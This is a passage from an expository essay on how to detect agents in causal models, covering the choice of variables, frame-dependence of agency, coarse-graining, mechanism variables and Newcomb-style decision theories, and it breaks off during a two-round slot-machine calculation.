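The same rule applies to the mouse on ice. If the model omits the variable for getting cheese, the mouse's final position is labelled a utility. If it omits the variable for the mouse's choice, the position is labelled a decision, because where the mouse ends up depends on where the cheese usually is. Omitting the position changes no labels, since the mouse's choice still adapts for the sake of getting cheese.

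When a graph omits a utility variable, the variables that get its label instead can be odd choices. Suppose a graph includes the mouse's choice, the mouse's position and the cheese's location, which the mouse cannot see, but leaves out whether the mouse gets the cheese. The mouse's position and the cheese's location are both parents of the missing utility variable, so both are labelled as utilities. An analyst who took these labels at face value would conclude that the mouse cares about the cheese's location for its own sake, even though the mouse cannot influence it.

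Kenton and colleagues' rule and their correctness theorem both assume that a system has certain decisions and utilities "in reality", whether or not the model includes them. This suggests that the labels depend on the choice of variables only in a mild sense, in which small graphs are incomplete and a graph with all the relevant variables gives the true labels.

It is less clear that a complete graph always exists. A client may have ordered the thermometer, and if the designer draws whatever the client orders, adding the order to the graph turns the blueprint into a chance variable. The client may want correct readings only because accurate thermometers sell, and then adding sales turns correctness into a chance variable too. The labels stop changing only if the modeller reaches something that somebody wants for its own sake, and a choice that doesn't just carry out someone else's choice.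 It is harder to imagine where this ends for a large firm than for a person who wants money to feed their children.

### The four conditions of agency

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point from labels to agency. They adapt four conditions from earlier work in cognitive science and biology: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires making a choice first. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

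An example from the physicist Niels Bohr illustrates the choice of boundary between an agent and its environment. When a person uses a stick to feel their way, one can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, treating the earlier layers as part of the environment. The best policy can depend on where the boundary lies.

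To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The wall's movement starts outside the wall. They cite Kenton and colleagues for the claim that a causal test of this difference depends entirely on the choice of variables.

Any behaviour fits some goal, even the behaviour of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to choose which goals count.

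Whether a system meets the last condition, adjusting to inputs, depends on which changes count as adjustment. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold, so its output changes with its input. But its rule never changes, so one could also say that it doesn't adjust.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They give no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no formal proof that agency depends on one, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

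The four parts of the argument are not equally strong. A person with a stick and a person without one are different systems, so you would expect some of their properties to differ. A car with its driver weighs more than the car alone, but that doesn't make weight frame-dependent. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may be a special case, but reply that their argument doesn't rest on it alone.

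As for the source of action, they claim that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. The mouse example shows this, but the thermometer example doesn't, because all three of its graphs contain an agent. Suppose the mouse cannot see the cheese, and an observer records only which way the mouse sets off and where the cheese is. The direction the mouse habitually takes still depends on where the cheese usually is. The second test for a terminal edge is whether this response disappears when the mouse's choice has no effects. The graph contains no effects to remove, so the response remains, the edge fails the test, and the algorithm finds no decision. The observer could not distinguish this mouse from a toy whose gears warp to produce the same response for some unrelated reason, so the algorithm's result reflects a lack of evidence for an agent and is not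 evidence that there is none.

### Does relative mean arbitrary?

Rajcic and Søgaard draw a stronger conclusion than Abel and colleagues. They hold that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, so it cannot reveal an objective property of that system. In their view, several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

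They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. Many different sets of weights can do the same job, which makes it hard to identify the task from raw weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard note that the classifier may be at fault. Sorting points into two groups is also hardly a goal in the sense that a mouse has goals.

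In practice they are more moderate, and accept that these measures can be useful as long as people state the assumptions behind them and use them in suitable settings.

Neither pair of conclusions follows merely from the labels being relative to the variables modelled. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone who measures will agree. Likewise, "the thermometer is a decision" is incomplete without a graph, but "the thermometer is a decision in the graph T → C" is either true or false, regardless of the modeller's opinion.

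*How Do Causes Depend on Us*, a philosophy paper about causation, distinguishes two kinds of dependence. In the first, a claim is true only relative to something the sentence leaves out, as with the passenger's speed. In the second, the world contains many equally real structures, and facts about us explain why one of them matters to us. The labels seem to depend on us in both ways, because their truth is relative to a set of variables and our interests explain why we look at that set. Neither kind of dependence lets us make a label true by deciding that it is.

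So when Abel and colleagues call the choices behind a frame "arbitrary", this can apply at most to the choice of frame, not to the labels that follow from it. Even for the choice of frame, the word is too strong. In physics one can convert a speed from any frame to any other, but in the thermometer example the conversion works in only one direction. Someone who has the model with all three variables can work out the labels in both smaller graphs, while someone who has only T and C cannot recover the blueprint. This is a reason to trust the larger model when it and a smaller one seem to disagree.

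Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly objects that the results of modelling agents from outside, as Kenton and colleagues' method does, may vary with the level of agency that the observer assumes. The passenger's speed is a good reply to the first objection, because it is relative to the track without being a property of whoever measures it.

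Kagan and colleagues propose to look instead at how a system processes information, and divide systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react to their current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have internal states, so past inputs can affect their response, but they always transform information in the same way.
- Class III systems change the way they transform information as a result of their own past activity.

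They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough. A mouse that learns passes, while the wind-up toy fails.

We can apply this test without asking what the system wants, but we still need a frame. The learning mouse is in Class III if we say that it changes its rule after each run, but in Class II if we say that it follows a single fixed rule that takes everything that has ever happened to it as input. Thermostats are also hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as an example of Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats as an example of Class II, although "bang-bang control" is the engineers' name for switching something fully on or fully off. Perhaps they have in mind a thermostat that remembers whether it is already heating, but somebody still has to decide whether that memory is part of the system.

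### Does agency survive a coarser model?

Tom Everitt expects the presence of agency to be robust to coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed model with one that has fewer variables. He doesn't expect the same of the number of agents or the labels, and he had no results to support this when he wrote it.

The actor-critic system shows how the number of agents can depend on which variables are modelled. Suppose one action earns a reward of 3 and another a reward of 5. The critic learns to predict these rewards, and the actor picks the action with the higher prediction. If the rewards swap, the critic learns the new values and the actor switches. But if someone holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps choosing the same action, because it responds only to the predictions. A graph that includes the critic therefore has two agents, and neither has the reward as its utility.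 If the modeller leaves out the critic and keeps only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the action responds directly to changes in the rewards, so the graph has one agent with the reward as its utility.

Kenton and colleagues called both graphs accurate without proving it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply a proof. They count a coarse model as faithful if it meets the following condition for every intervention that has a counterpart in it:

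```
summary of (the result of the detailed intervention)
    = result of (the summary of that intervention)
```

In other words, changing the detailed system and then summarising the result gives the same probabilities as summarising the change and applying it to the coarse model. A stricter version of this condition also requires that every possible change to a mechanism in the coarse model be achievable through some change to the detailed system. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent graph of the actor-critic system meets the stricter version, and that its agent always responds with the best policy for getting reward.

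They also prove that coarse-graining cannot create agents where there were none, at least under certain conditions. Any variable can trivially be treated as an agent with a constant utility, since every action is then equally good. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given what it observes, changes with circumstances. In a model that meets the stricter version, a coarse variable is at most a trivial agent if the detailed mechanisms behind it never respond to anything and the coarse model keeps all the different values of the variable's parents separate.

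An example shows why merging the parents' values could cause trouble. A heater comes on only on cold days. In a normal season of 100 days, 30 are cold, 30 are mild and 40 are hot. A modeller who merges cold and mild into "not hot" finds that the heater is on for half of the days that are not hot. In a season with 45 cold days and 15 mild ones, it is on for three quarters of them. The heater's rule seems to have adapted to the climate, although it never changed. (Kenton and colleagues' second test would still stop it from being a decision, because the share would rise even if the heater had no effect on the room.)

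The thermometer example is consistent with this result. In the graph T → C, T is a decision only because leaving out the blueprint made the designer's adaptive rule part of M_T. If nobody had adapted anything, none of the three graphs would have contained a decision.

Agency can be lost in a coarser model, however. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen benefits from some pollution at home but suffers from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed how much each country would then pollute. They asked how well one could predict this by treating each country as a single agent with preferences of the same form. The baseline was a prediction that the changes would have no effect:

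| How citizens' votes determine pollution | Error if each country is an agent | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, in which people pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

In the first two cases, treating countries as agents removes about 95 and 89 per cent of the error. In the third it makes the prediction worse, even though every citizen is still an agent. The modeller could group citizens into countries in all three cases, but whether the group behaved like an agent depended on how it voted. The third result doesn't prove that such a country cannot be an agent, because the researchers assumed a particular form of preferences and used a neural network to translate citizens' preferences into national ones. The network may have failed to find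 a good translation.

Everitt's expectation thus has partial support in one direction. Under the conditions of the theorem, a coarser model may hide agency but does not add it.

### A world made of squares

Both directions start with variables that already represent things such as actions and rewards. One objection to Kenton and colleagues' method uses the example of a game world in which each variable represents a location and its value is whatever is there, such as grass, stone or part of an animal. No single variable represents an agent, because agents move between locations.

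In the mouse's world, such a model would have one variable for whether the mouse is in the left-hand square and another for the right-hand square. Both are children of the missing decision, so by the rule for omitted variables both become decisions. In a larger world, the same would happen to the variable for every square that the mouse might enter. A diagram that labels all these variables as decisions is not much use to anyone who wants to understand the mouse, but it isn't entirely absurd, since an agent in an influence diagram is always a group of decisions and utilities rather than a single variable.

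Another, more technical reason to reject it is that an experimenter cannot set "mouse on the left" and "mouse on the right" independently, because the mouse can't be in both squares at once. A better variable is the mouse's position, which is a function of all the squares. People find such variables without effort because they already know what a mouse is. Cohen (2022) observes in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* that existing causal frameworks give no guidance on choosing variables and rely heavily on human expertise to define them.

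### Rules for choosing variables

Kenton and colleagues advise that variables should represent things that matter, either as ways for an agent to influence the world or as valuable in themselves. It should be clear how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. A variable's values should cover all possibilities without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another, a rule that the squares break.

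The last rule can also exclude natural-looking utility variables. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine one agent that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another that wants as few as possible. If each agent has its own utility variable, the value of one logically determines the value of the other, without any causal link between them. They therefore include only the number of bicycles in the graph and treat each agent's utility as a function of it.

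Other rules concern how finely to divide a variable into values. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, merge values of a cause that have the same effect. If two brands of cigarettes are equally harmful, "smokes brand A" and "smokes brand B" become one value. Testing every original value could take many experiments, so they first merge values that look equivalent in observational data, then intervene only on the merged values. This works for all but a vanishingly small set of probability distributions. But the modeller has to choose the effect first. Two equally harmful brands may differ in price, and a smoker who cares about money would want to keep them separate. A modeller who is trying to find out what an agent cares about doesn't yet know which effects to use.

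*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a series of increasingly strict definitions of when one causal model is an abstraction of another. The strictest considers all potential interventions, not just a permitted list, so a modeller can't make a bad summary look good by leaving out the interventions on which it fails. Such definitions exclude misleading summaries, but more than one summary may satisfy them. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) studies the trade-off between keeping a coarse model consistent with the detailed one and preserving information. It compares four measures for different tasks and finds that different measures can lead to different abstractions.

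None of these rules selects one of the three thermometer graphs, because all three are well formed and describe the same events correctly. Abel and colleagues mention another possible principle, inspired by Dennett, which is to choose the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. That principle can decide between the graphs once somebody says which changes they want to predict. Suppose the workshop switches its convention without telling the designer. The first modeller can predict that users will get thermometers with the wrong scale. The second has no variable for the convention, so she cannot describe what went wrong. If she only wants to know what kind of thermometer the firm will sell in a country that uses Fahrenheit, her graph is good enough and simpler than the first modeller's.

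The regulator who suspects a firm of cutting its price to ruin a rival needs the larger kind of graph. If her graph includes the price and the rival's losses but omits the firm's later profits, the losses will be labelled a utility even if the firm cares only about money.

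## Whether an act is a free choice or an event with causes

Two people can agree on which variables to include and still treat one of them differently. A manager deciding what to charge treats the price as a free choice. She works out what would happen at each price and picks one. An economist who has studied her firm may treat the same price as the result of her costs, habits and rivals, and predict it with 90 per cent confidence. An influence diagram represents the manager's view by leaving the function for the decision unspecified, while an ordinary causal model represents the economist's.

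Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can view its act as both a free choice and an event with causes, and about what an agent should do if somebody has already predicted its act. The dispute matters for identifying decisions because some agents benefit from being predictable, and the experiments described earlier can fail to detect these agents.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn (2012) restates a principle he first defended in 1977, that a model of someone's decision should contain no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. She forms an intention from her beliefs and desires. She may then believe that she will carry it out, but that belief comes from the intention, so it can't help her form the intention.

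The principle implies that acts have no parents in the agent's own graph. If a variable has parents, the model must include the probability of each of its values given theirs, and a model without probabilities for acts can't include these. Heckerman and Shachter's rule that decisions have no causes can therefore rest on what is useful to a person who is deliberating, and needn't mean that human choices are uncaused.

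Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that people who are deliberating must regard every option as a real possibility, and should not assign probabilities to the options. His argument uses bets. Suppose going to a concert is worth 10 to Maria and staying at home is worth 6. Somebody offers her a bet that costs 4 and pays 5 if she goes. She now has four options:

| | Refuse the bet | Accept the bet |
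|---|---|---|
| Go to the concert | 10 | 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 |
| Stay at home | 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

Maria's best option is to accept the bet and go, whatever the price, as long as it is below 5. She would therefore pay almost 5 for a bet that pays 5. If the price she would pay measures her confidence, she is certain that she will go. Staying at home is then not a possibility, so it isn't an option. The same would happen in every decision, so the rules of rational choice would never have any options to exclude. Levi concludes that Maria should not have probabilities for what she will choose.

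Another problem with bets on one's own acts is that they can give the bettor a reason to change her plans. Maria would refuse a bet that costs 1.50 and pays 5 if she stays at home, because staying would then be worth only 9.50. She would accept one that costs 40 and pays 50, because staying would then be worth 16. The second bet has worse odds, but its larger gain makes her willing to change her plans. According to Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, this is one of the reasons Spohn and Levi give for thinking that betting odds on one's own options make no sense.

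Rabinowicz objects that a bet should measure what Maria would pay for it on its own. If she has any doubt that she will go, she may refuse to pay nearly 5 for it, since she could lose a lot and gain almost nothing. Levi replies that such doubt cannot arise, because Maria controls both whether she goes and whether she bets. On his view, if she lacks that control, she is predicting what she will do rather than deliberating about it. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for Levi's position and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options.

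The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure Maria's beliefs about her choice, but it doesn't show that she lacks such beliefs. A friend may be 90 per cent sure that she will go, and Maria, who knows her own habits, may agree while she is still making up her mind. Levi accepts that such beliefs can be coherent and objects only that they are useless for deliberation.

This weaker claim is enough to reconcile the manager's view with the economist's. Levi notes that the same proposition can describe an act in one decision problem and a state of the world in another. Whether Maria goes is a decision in her own diagram and a chance variable in the diagram of a friend deciding whether to save her a seat. A mechanised graph can represent both views, because the agent chooses D and the arrows into M_D show what its way of choosing depends on. Finding that a choice has causes is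 therefore no reason to stop calling it a decision, and if Kenton and colleagues are right, causes of a certain kind are the evidence that it is one.

### Newcomb's problem

Treating an act as a free choice and treating it as a predictable event can lead to different advice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice people make.

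Evidential decision theory tells you to condition on your act, which means treating it as evidence about what the predictor did:

```
take one box:     0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0         = 990,000
take both boxes:  0.99 × 1,000     + 0.01 × 1,001,000 =  11,000
```

Causal decision theory tells you to intervene on your act. The boxes are already full or empty, so the probability p that the million is there is the same whatever you do:

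```
take one box:     1,000,000p
take both boxes:  1,000,000p + 1,000
```

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 for every value of p. The problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion. Something about you explains both your choice and the prediction, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other.

People who take one box nearly always become millionaires, while people who take both almost never do. Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that this is no reason to be irrational. Spohn gave that answer for decades but now finds it self-pitying.

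Levi doubts that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem at all. Stories about the predictor often say how often its predictions come true, which is different from how often it foresees each choice. Suppose it has made 10,000 predictions, of which 100 were "one box" and 9,900 were "both", and 99 per cent of each kind came true:

| | Took one box | Took both |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted "one box" | 99 | 1 |
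| Predicted "both" | 99 | 9,801 |

Only half of the 198 people who took one box found the million. Conditioning on the act now gives one-boxing a value of 500,000, not 990,000, which is still far better than the roughly 1,100 for taking both. To calculate these values from the predictor's record, you need to know how common each prediction is. But that information also implies that you will take one box with probability 198/10,000, or about 2 per cent, and Levi holds that you should not assign such a probability while deliberating. His objection has less force if you are told directly in the story how often the predictor foresees each choice, because he allows probabilities for outcomes given an act.

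### Whether choosing is an intervention

Glymour and Meek (1994) argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* that causal and evidential decision theorists need not disagree about what is rational. Both can maximise expected utility given what the agent does, but they disagree about what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, one can condition on the event of taking both boxes, or on an intervention, which is an action that brings this event about from outside the system. In a graph, the intervention is an extra variable with no causes and an arrow into the choice. It shares no cause with the prediction, so conditioning on it doesn't change the probabilities for what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes is better by 1,000. Stern quotes Glymour and Meek in *Decision and Intervention* as saying that the dispute is about "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making". Causal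 decision theorists think that an intervention occurs when someone decides, and evidential decision theorists think that it does not.

This turns a dispute about rationality into one about how to represent a choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that you have good reason to think your choice in Newcomb's problem is not an intervention, because you should be confident that the predictor has foreseen it. If your decision were independent of everything the predictor knew, the predictor could not be right 99 times in 100.

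In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes a possible reply, that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a genuine choice is an intervention. On this view, you should choose as if you were intervening, even if you are almost sure that you aren't. This is odd advice, since following it means ignoring the situation you believe you are in.

Stern also shows that treating an act as an intervention doesn't always lead to the advice of causal decision theory. In one example, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. The cause could be a serious genetic condition or smoking during pregnancy, which is less dangerous for the baby. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. To add numbers, suppose that one baby in ten has the condition, that either cause always leads to a low weight, and that nothing else does. If she doesn't smoke, the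 baby must have the condition. If she smokes, the probability of the condition is one in ten. Smoking is therefore good news about the baby's genes, although it can't change them. This is true even if her smoking is an intervention, because she already knows one of its effects, the baby's weight.

To repair the approach, Stern considers a strict view of choice, on which the objective chances just before a genuine choice must not favour any option. He thinks this view has advantages, but he does not settle whether it is true. It would be a bad test for decision variables in an influence diagram. A hungry mouse that sees cheese on the right is much more likely to go right than left, so its move would not count as a genuine choice.

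### Spohn's argument for one-boxing

Spohn keeps causal decision theory but argues that it recommends taking one box. His argument separates the act from the decision, the state of mind that settles what the act will be. He starts with the toxin puzzle, in which a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you will get the money even if you don't drink. At noon there is no reason to drink, because the scan is already done. But a firm decision to drink, made before midnight, causes both the scan's result and the drinking. The $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, so it is rational to decide to drink, and then to do it.

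Spohn applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem. Let B* be the decision. There are two possible graphs:

```
Spohn:   B* → act    B* → prediction
Eells:   X → B*      X → prediction      B* → act
```

In Spohn's graph, you decide early enough for your decision to influence the prediction. Deciding to take one box then helps cause the million to be there, without backward causation. In the other graph, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, some earlier factor X causes both the decision and the prediction, so your decision has no influence on the boxes and you should take both.

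Two variations on the smoking lesion illustrate the difference. If the lesion causes cancer and smoking is harmless, someone who wants to smoke has no reason to abstain. If the desire to smoke causes cancer, it is better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. Spohn thinks that Newcomb's problem is like the second variation.

If the modeller leaves B* out of Spohn's graph, the smaller graph has an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. This arrow stands for the omitted common cause and does not mean that the act changes the past.

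Spohn admits a weak point in his account. People usually hear about the boxes only when standing in front of them, which seems too late for their decision to influence the prediction. He suggests that they may have been committed to one box all along without having thought about it, just as most people believe that no polar bears live in Africa before anyone asks them. This could be true of some people, but if the predictor relies on a trait that existed before any such commitment, Eells's graph is the right one and Spohn's own reasoning favours taking both boxes.

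### Choosing an act or a decision rule

A decision rule is a more precise candidate for what the predictor responds to. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent Newcomb's problem with a choice D, a prediction P, a utility U and their mechanisms, leaving out the mechanism for U because it plays no part in the argument:

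```
between object-level variables:    D → U    P → U
from mechanisms to variables:      M_D → D    M_P → P
between mechanisms:                M_D → M_P
```

The last arrow means that the prediction depends on your decision rule. Unlike in an influence diagram, D has a probability distribution, contrary to Spohn's original principle. Decision theories then differ in how they use the graph:

- Evidential decision theory conditions on D. Your choice is evidence about your decision rule, and so about the prediction.
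- Causal decision theory intervenes on D. This cuts the arrow from M_D to D, so your choice is no longer evidence about the prediction.
- Functional decision theory intervenes on M_D. This affects utility through both the choice and the prediction, so you take one box.

Some of these calculations correspond to different experiments. If an experimenter waits until the predictor has filled the boxes and then tosses a coin to decide what each person takes, those who take both boxes will get 1,000 more on average. If she instead gives people a decision rule before the predictor studies them, the one-boxers will average 990,000 and the two-boxers 11,000. Both results can be right about the same predictor because the first experiment is what Hammond and colleagues call a post-policy intervention and the second is a pre-policy intervention.

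Decision theories also differ in how they use observations. In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if it predicts that you would take one box on seeing it. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, you should take both boxes even if you see the million. But people who always take both boxes rarely see the million, and they average 11,000. People who take one box when the million is there, and both when it isn't, average 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010. An *updateless* theory recommends this second rule because it compares whole decision rules without using what the agent has observed. An *updateful* theory compares acts given what the agent has observed.

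This variant also shows why the prediction should depend on the decision rule rather than the act. Suppose the predictor tried to predict the act itself, and you followed the rule "take one box only if the million is missing". Every prediction would then be wrong, so the predictor could not be right 99 times in 100. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this contradiction by having the predictor foresee how you would respond to a full box.

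Their last test case is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who runs the same source code. If intervening on your decision rule means physically changing your copy of the program, the twin is unaffected. If it means changing what the code does wherever it runs, the twin changes too. Functional theories use this second notion, which MacDermott and colleagues call logical causation. The two distinctions give six theories:

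| Theory | What it does | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | conditions on the act | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | intervenes on the act | both | both | defect |
| Updateful functional | intervenes on the act, with logical causation | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | conditions on the rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | intervenes on the rule | one box | one box | defect |
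| Functional | intervenes on the rule, with logical causation | one box | one box | cooperate |

An experimenter can measure the effects of a physical intervention by assigning acts or decision rules at random. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to measure the effects of a logical intervention. They suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only correlations and its recommendations seem to differ only in problems that may not be well defined.

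### An agent that works through its decision rule

If an agent can benefit from its decision rule without benefiting from its act, a procedure that looks for the effects of acts may overlook it. Kenton and colleagues describe such a case with two agents. Here is a version of it with a story added. Ada shops at either the north or the south market (A) and doesn't mind which. Ben sets up his stall at one of them (B) before he sees where she goes, and earns 1 if she comes to his market (U_B). Ada owns a café next to the north market, which earns 1 if Ben's stall is there, because the stall attracts customers (U_A). The arrows are:

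```
A → U_B    B → U_B    B → U_A
```

Where Ada shops today has no effect on her café today, because Ben has already set up. But if she always shops in the north, Ben learns to go there, and the café earns 1 every day. Her influence runs from M_A to M_B, then to B and U_A.

An experimenter following Kenton and colleagues' procedure would test whether Ada's decision rule responds to her utility by moving the café to the south market while holding all the other mechanisms fixed, including Ben's rule. Ada then has nothing to gain by changing her habit, since Ben won't follow her. She stays with the same market, so the procedure labels A and U_A as chance variables. It correctly labels B as a decision and U_B as a utility. The resulting diagram shows Ben as the only agent and Ada as part of his surroundings.

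The mistake comes from the assumption of separate agents, which fails here because no path leads from A to U_A. The assumptions of optimal play and fixed tie-breaks also exclude Ada's strategy, because under them each agent chooses its best response to the other's rule instead of using its own rule to change the other's.

An experiment based on Kenton and colleagues' procedure would expose the mistake, though they do not propose it themselves. The experimenter first moves the café while Ben remains free to adapt. If Ada starts shopping in the south, her habit depends on where the café is, but she might simply like to shop close to work. So the experimenter then pays Ben to stay at one market whatever Ada does, makes sure Ada knows this, and moves the café again. Ada will still follow the café if she shops near it for convenience, but she will have no reason to if she was trying to attract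 Ben.

The ordinary Newcomb problem doesn't lead to this error, because taking the second box adds 1,000, so there is a causal path from the act to the utility. The error would be worse for two neighbours who each clear snow from the other's path because each expects the other to stop if they don't. In a graph of a single day, each act affects only the other person's utility. With either neighbour's rule held fixed, the other gains nothing by clearing snow, so the procedure would find no agents.

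Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence their utility through their decision rules. The answer may depend on what the agent compares. If Ada picks a market at random each morning and compares the café's takings on north days and south days, she will find no difference, because Ben can't know where she is going. If she instead shops in the north for a month and then in the south for a month, she will find that the café does better in the north month, once Ben has learned where she shops.

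## What counts as a policy, and whether training is part of the system

Ada's month of shopping at the north market can be described as thirty choices under one rule or as one choice with thirty parts. The adaptation test checks for changes in a rule, so before running it we have to decide which part of her behaviour is the rule and which parts are acts that follow from it. In a mechanised graph, this means dividing the variables into mechanism variables and object-level variables, and the division can determine whether the test identifies an agent.

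### One causal model, drawn twice

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the problem with their mouse on dry ground. It sees where the cheese is (S), moves (D), and gets the cheese or doesn't (T). If all three are ordinary variables, the graph has no arrows between mechanisms, and so no decision. But the location of the cheese also determines how T depends on D, since going right succeeds only if the cheese is on the right. A modeller can therefore treat the location as the mechanism for T:

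```
without mechanism variables:    S → D    S → T    D → T
with mechanism variables:       M_T → M_D → D    M_T → T    D → T
```

The second graph describes essentially the same causal model as the first, but Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the second. MacDermott and colleagues object that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism.

This objection can be partly answered. Algorithm 1 in Kenton and colleagues stops with an error if an object-level variable has no mechanism, so it would reject the first graph rather than report that there is no agent. If we complete that graph by adding mechanisms for S, D and T, the mouse's rule becomes "go towards the cheese", which stays the same wherever the cheese usually is, because the mouse can see it. But an experimenter could change M_T by carrying the mouse to the opposite side after it sets off, in every run. A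 mouse that learns will then start walking away from the cheese, and because its rule has changed, D is a decision again. For this mouse, the two ways of drawing the graph give D the same label, but through different experiments.

MacDermott and colleagues solve this problem by not using mechanism variables. Their measure, MEG, uses an ordinary causal graph, so this division can't affect it.

### Objections from Carey and Leventov

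Ryan Carey objects that physical systems don't come already divided, so an experimenter needs to know both what counts as the policy and which of the policy's causes represent the agent's influence on the world. An act can't cause the policy that produced it, so the agent can respond only to something that represents the act's effects, such as a memory of earlier acts or a forecast.

Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He also asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen and, if so, how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle must be. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

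In the same discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, Roman Leventov argued that there is no clear boundary between mechanism variables and object-level variables. If nobody can change a mechanism, and people know about it only from the object-level variable it is supposed to govern, the modeller could have imagined it. Leventov would then reverse the arrow, so that it runs from the object-level variable to the mechanism. In the mouse example, the mouse sees where it ends up and forms a belief about the ice. The "mechanism" is that belief, and the mouse's position causes it.

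This is a fair warning about mechanisms that nobody can intervene on. It matters less for the ice, because an experimenter can scatter grit on it and measure how often the mouse slips before the mouse has learned anything.

Leventov's other objection is that people can change a policy after one event, whereas Kenton and colleagues assume that policies stay fixed within a single interaction. Suppose a shopkeeper gives credit to everyone until one customer cheats her, and then gives credit to nobody. Other customers may know that she would react this way and behave better because of it, so a model that leaves out the reaction will also get their behaviour wrong. A mechanised graph can't directly represent the cheating changing her rule, because it doesn't allow arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms. Algorithm 1 would again stop with an error.

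### Two rounds at a slot machine

Everitt's reply to Carey was that repeated play supplies the division. The appendix of *Discovering Agents* derives it in four steps for two rounds of the slot-machine example, where an algorithm picks a lever (X) and receives a payout (U):

```
1. Draw both rounds:
       X₁ → U₁    X₂ → U₂

2. Add a mechanism for each variable, and let the second-round
   rule depend on what happened in the first round:
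       M_X1 → X₁    M_U1 → U₁    M_X2 → X₂    M_U2 → U₂
       X₁ → M_X2    U₁ → M_X2

3. Leave X₁ and U₁ out. Paths through them become direct arrows:
       M_U1 → M_X2    M_X1 → M_X2

4. Merge M_X1 with M_X2, and M_U1 with M_U2:
       M_X → X → U    M_U → U    M_U → M_X
```

In step 2, two arrows run from ordinary variables to a mechanism, just as they would for the shopkeeper. Step 3 removes them by treating the first round as part of how the second-round rule came about. After step 4 merges M_X1 and M_X2 into M_X, setting M_X means setting the rule in both rounds, while observing M_X means observing the second-round rule. The arrow from M_X1 to M_X2 disappears because a variable can't have an arrow to itself.

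Numbers show what the last arrow means. Say the left lever pays out with probability 0.8 and the right lever with probability 0.2. The algorithm picks its first lever by tossing a coin. It then stays with a lever that paid and switches away from one that didn't. In the second round it picks the left lever with probability

```
0.5 × 0.8  (picked left, was paid, stayed)
+ 0.5 × 0.8  (picked right, was not paid, switched)  =  0.8
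```

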